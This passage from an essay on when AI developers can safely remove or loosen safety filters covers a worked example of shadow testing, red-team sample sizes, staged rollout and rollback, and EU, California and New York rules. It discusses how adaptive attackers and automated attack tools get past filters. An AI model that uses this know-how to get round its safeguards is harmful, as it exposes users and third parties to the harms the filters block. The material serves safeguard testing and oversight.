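| Grok's images | Too weak to stop millions of images | Almost nothing | Harm on a large scale |
| AISI's tests | The models' training and general monitoring | Outsiders had to fall for the attack | Attempts on real people, but no harm found |

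Removal looks safest where another layer covers the same requests and the removed layer did little by itself. ChatGPT's warnings fit this description. Gemini's filters may fit it too, if the model's training is as effective as Google claims. Removal is riskier where the output does harm immediately or the model can act on the outside world, because nobody has a chance to correct what the remaining layers miss.

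The AISI case also shows that a removal can become unsafe even if the safeguards don't change again. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Google's default carries the same risk because it applies automatically to every model after Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one model's good behavior without the filters is only weak evidence that its successors will behave well.

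Five cases can't show how often removing a layer does harm, partly because harmful removals get more publicity. They can lead to headlines and lawsuits, while a harmless removal may get only a line in the release notes. This makes removal look more dangerous than it is. But developers also choose which layers to remove, and they presumably start with those they believe are useless. The harmless cases are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer removed a filter that was preventing harm.

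Some harms are also easier to see than others. Researchers could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public, but a harmful answer in a private chat may never become public. The benefits of a looser rule are even harder to observe. OpenAI says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and someone who sought help because the chatbot kept talking has no reason to sue. The record includes no rare catastrophes, so none of these cases is evidence that a developer could safely remove a filter against engineered pandemics.

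## Testing a change and reversing it

None of the companies in those cases published a controlled test of the layer it removed, but a developer can run one before most users notice any change. For example, a hypothetical medical-information service has a filter that blocks every question about a toxic dose, even when a nurse asks. It wants to allow these questions unless something in the conversation suggests that the user means to harm someone.

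The service starts by writing down why the filter exists and what would count as failure. The purpose should be specific enough for a test result to contradict it, which "keep users safe" is not. For example, the purpose could be to withhold information about toxic doses from people who have shown an intention to harm themselves or others. The change fails if it lets through a request from such a person that the old filter would have blocked, or if outside attackers' success rate rises by more than one percentage point. Setting these limits before the results arrive stops the team from choosing whichever measure looks best. If nobody remembers why the filter exists, the service should test the system with the filter on and off before assuming that it does nothing.

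### The shadow run

For a month the old filter keeps making the decisions, while the service records what the new one would have done. The invented traffic is a million requests:

| | New filter allows | New filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter allows | 993,800 | 200 |
| Old filter blocks | 3,800 | 2,200 |

The two versions give different results for 4,000 of the 1,000,000 requests, so the reviewers can concentrate on those. Clinicians read all 200 newly blocked requests and a random 600 of the 3,800 newly allowed ones. In three of the 600, the user had mentioned suicide several messages earlier. The new filter had checked only the latest message, so the service retrains it to check the whole conversation and repeats the run.

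The second run produces similar totals, and the clinicians find no harmful requests in a fresh sample of 600. The true share could still be as high as 3/600, or 0.5%, which would mean about 19 harmful requests a month among the 3,800.

A shadow run measures false refusals much better than misses. Attackers can't search for weaknesses in a filter whose decisions they never see, so the attacks in the traffic are still aimed at the old one. If the new filter reads answers, it also has nothing to judge when the old filter blocks a request before the model answers. The service has to generate the missing answers without sending them to anyone.

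### How many attacks are enough

Outsiders should then attack the new version, because the people who wrote its rules are likely to miss the gaps in them. They learn more if they can also test the model without its filters. Signatories to the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI generally promise independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

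If 3,000 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Comparing two versions that both let some attacks through takes more work. To tell success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the number of attempts on each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose the old filter lets through 4.4% of attacks, as Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers did, and the new one lets through 6%. Then

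n = 7.84 × 0.0985 / 0.000256 ≈ 3,000

With only 500 attempts per version, the test would miss this increase about four times in five, and a careless developer might report that the change made no difference.

Sending the same attacks to both versions can greatly reduce the number of attacks needed, because only attacks that get past just one version provide information about the difference. If 2.0% get past only the new filter and 0.4% get past only the old one, about 730 attacks would be enough to detect the difference.

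The 0.1% bound and the comparison are both too optimistic when attackers adapt. The calculations assume that each attempt is drawn independently from a fixed set of attacks. But 3,000 attempts might be 300 rewordings of each of ten disguises, which could provide little more information than ten independent attempts, for which the upper bound is 26%. Real attackers also keep trying, and someone with a 0.1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. They can then reuse whatever worked. A new disguise designed to get past the new filter might succeed almost every time, whether the measured rate was 4.4% or 6%.

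Recent results from Anthropic suggest how much human testers can miss. The company built an automated attacker and compared its results with those of earlier bug bounties on three generations of Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers. On eight questions per generation, the automated attacker matched the best human entry once and beat it the other 23 times. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't check the comparison. If it holds up, developers can run a serious attack on every new version of a filter, but well-equipped attackers may be able to build a similar tool.

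### A small release and a way back

The service next gives the new filter to 5% of its users. It assigns the filter by account. If it chose a filter for each request instead, a blocked user could resend the question until the looser filter allowed it. An attacker with many accounts may still find the looser filter.

At this stage the new filter allows about 190 requests a month that the old one would have blocked, few enough for clinicians to read every one along with its answer. This review is probably the most useful part of a staged release. The release can also reveal faults that appear only when the filter's decisions take effect, such as an app that shows an error instead of the answer, but it won't reveal a harm that occurs once in many millions of requests.

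Before the release, the service should set the limits that would make it return to the old filter. The 5% group sends about 11,700 requests a week, and based on the shadow run, the new filter is expected to block 28 of them. Random variation alone would rarely take the count below 12 or above 44, so the service returns to the old filter if a week's count falls outside that range. The lower limit matters because a broken filter may block nothing, and users won't complain about that.

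Limits that are too tight cause needless reversals. If a daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. At 0.1% per check, it is about 3%. Serious misses need a separate rule. If a user who had shown an intention to harm received an answer that the old filter would have blocked, one confirmed case is enough to reverse the change while the service investigates.

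The service can apply that rule only if it knows what the old filter would have done. It can find out by keeping the old filter running in shadow mode after the release, which also keeps the filter ready for use. Engineers should practise switching back and time how long it takes. If the old filter is a probe and the model has changed since, they also have to reset its threshold. Switching back can't retrieve answers that users have already received. If the service replaced the old filter because attackers had learned to beat it, temporarily blocking the whole subject may be safer than switching back.

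Public accounts of real changes contain little about how they were tested or how they could be reversed. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's revised biology filter in August, it didn't mention a shadow run, a staged release or thresholds for reversing the change, though it may have used all three.

### Harms that nobody traces

Block rates change on the day of a release, and complaints arrive soon after. Reports of jailbreaks, which Anthropic collects through bug bounties and an email address for users, take longer. A poisoning or a cyberattack may be discovered months later, and investigators may never learn that the person responsible used a chatbot.

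Evidence of whether loosening a filter did harm may be gone, because Anthropic deletes Fable traffic after 30 days in almost all cases. Conversations that the loosened filter no longer flags could show such harm, but they are presumably among the least likely to be kept. A developer can keep each request's filter version and score after deleting the text. This is less intrusive than keeping the conversation, and it would at least show which filter was running at the time.

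In ordinary use, this imbalance favours removing filters. Every complaint counts against the filter, and a year without incidents looks like proof that nobody needed it. After a publicised incident, the pressure is to make filters stricter, because everyone can see the victim or the jailbreak but nobody yet knows whom a stricter filter will wrongly block. The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned in July fits this pattern. It also blocked more ordinary coding.

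A developer can counter both pressures by requiring the same tests for tightening a filter as for loosening it. If an emergency leaves no time for a shadow run, the stricter version should expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it based on evidence gathered since the change.

### Who decides and who must know

Laws and codes for AI developers mostly regulate models and written safety policies, and a separate filter doesn't fit neatly into either category. The EU's code gives providers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable, and the European Commission's text requires them to update it if that explanation "has been materially undermined". When a deliberate change to a model triggers the update, the new report and a full risk assessment "need to be completed before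 the change is made available on the market". Signatories must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of its confirmation.

The text is unclear on whether replacing a separate filter counts as changing the model. If it doesn't, the developer only has to finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time". A developer whose case for safety depends on the filter should follow the stricter rule, because the risk is the same either way. Signatories must also reassess their whole safety framework if safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". A narrower filter that stops as many attacks as before wouldn't trigger this duty. The code even counts reducing biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" as an advance in safety.

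California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the law known as SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a "material modification" to the framework must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they deploy "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The section does not separately require developers to announce a changed filter, and it leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide what is substantial. But a developer that has promised a particular filter in its framework could break the law by quietly removing it.

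New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly identical duties from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) also give a large developer thirty days to publish a materially modified framework and its justification. A companion bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allows fines for a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

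Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary but mentions changes to safeguards. Anthropic describes its safeguards in a Risk Report every three to six months. It promises to keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report, so the public could learn of a change months afterwards. The company should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes "do not significantly increase the level of risk". For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". A developer could meet such a standard on a fixed list of old attacks while newer ones got through. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety roadmap that it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

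The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report. This is a sensible check on the argument that a capability is available elsewhere, but it applies to the report, not to each filter change. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53, so a change to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* alone may not trigger the law's 30-day deadline.

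Under the EU code's model arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. A small company can apply the same principle by having the product team propose a change and someone who isn't responsible for user growth decide whether to make it.

### A decision record

The medical-information service builds on another company's model, so the duties above probably don't apply to it directly. It can still record its decision on one page. All the entries are invented:

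| Entry | Decision on the toxic-dose filter |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep toxic doses, and ways to conceal a poisoning, from users who show an intention to harm themselves or others |
| Problem | Version 3 blocks 6,000 of a million requests a month; nearly all those that clinicians sampled were legitimate |
| Change | Version 4 reads the whole conversation and allows dose questions unless it finds signs of harmful intent; users who mention self-harm see a helpline |
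| Failure | Version 4 allows a request from someone who has shown harmful intent that version 3 would have blocked, or attacks succeed over 1 percentage point more often |
| Shadow run | First run failed: 3 harmful requests in 600 newly allowed. After retraining: 0 in 600, so at most about 0.5% |
| Outside attacks | Of 3,000 attacks sent to both versions, 126 beat version 3 and 135 beat version 4. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.1 to +0.7 points, inside the limit |
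| Remaining doubts | Some users in crisis reveal nothing in the conversation; attackers have had only two weeks with version 4 |
| Benefit and risk | About 3,600 fewer blocks a month, against at most about 19 more harmful requests allowed |
| Release | 5% of accounts for a month, with clinicians reading every newly allowed exchange; then 25% for a month; then everyone |
| Return to version 3 | One confirmed failure with a real user, or weekly blocks in the 5% group below 12 or above 44; engineers recalculate the range for each stage |
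| Way back | Version 3 stays in shadow for six months; the engineer on duty can restore it without further approval, and took eight minutes in rehearsal |
| Decision | The head of product proposed the change; the medical director approved it |
| People to tell | The model's supplier and support staff before release; users in the release notes |
| Next review | Three months after full release, or before any change of model, whichever comes first |
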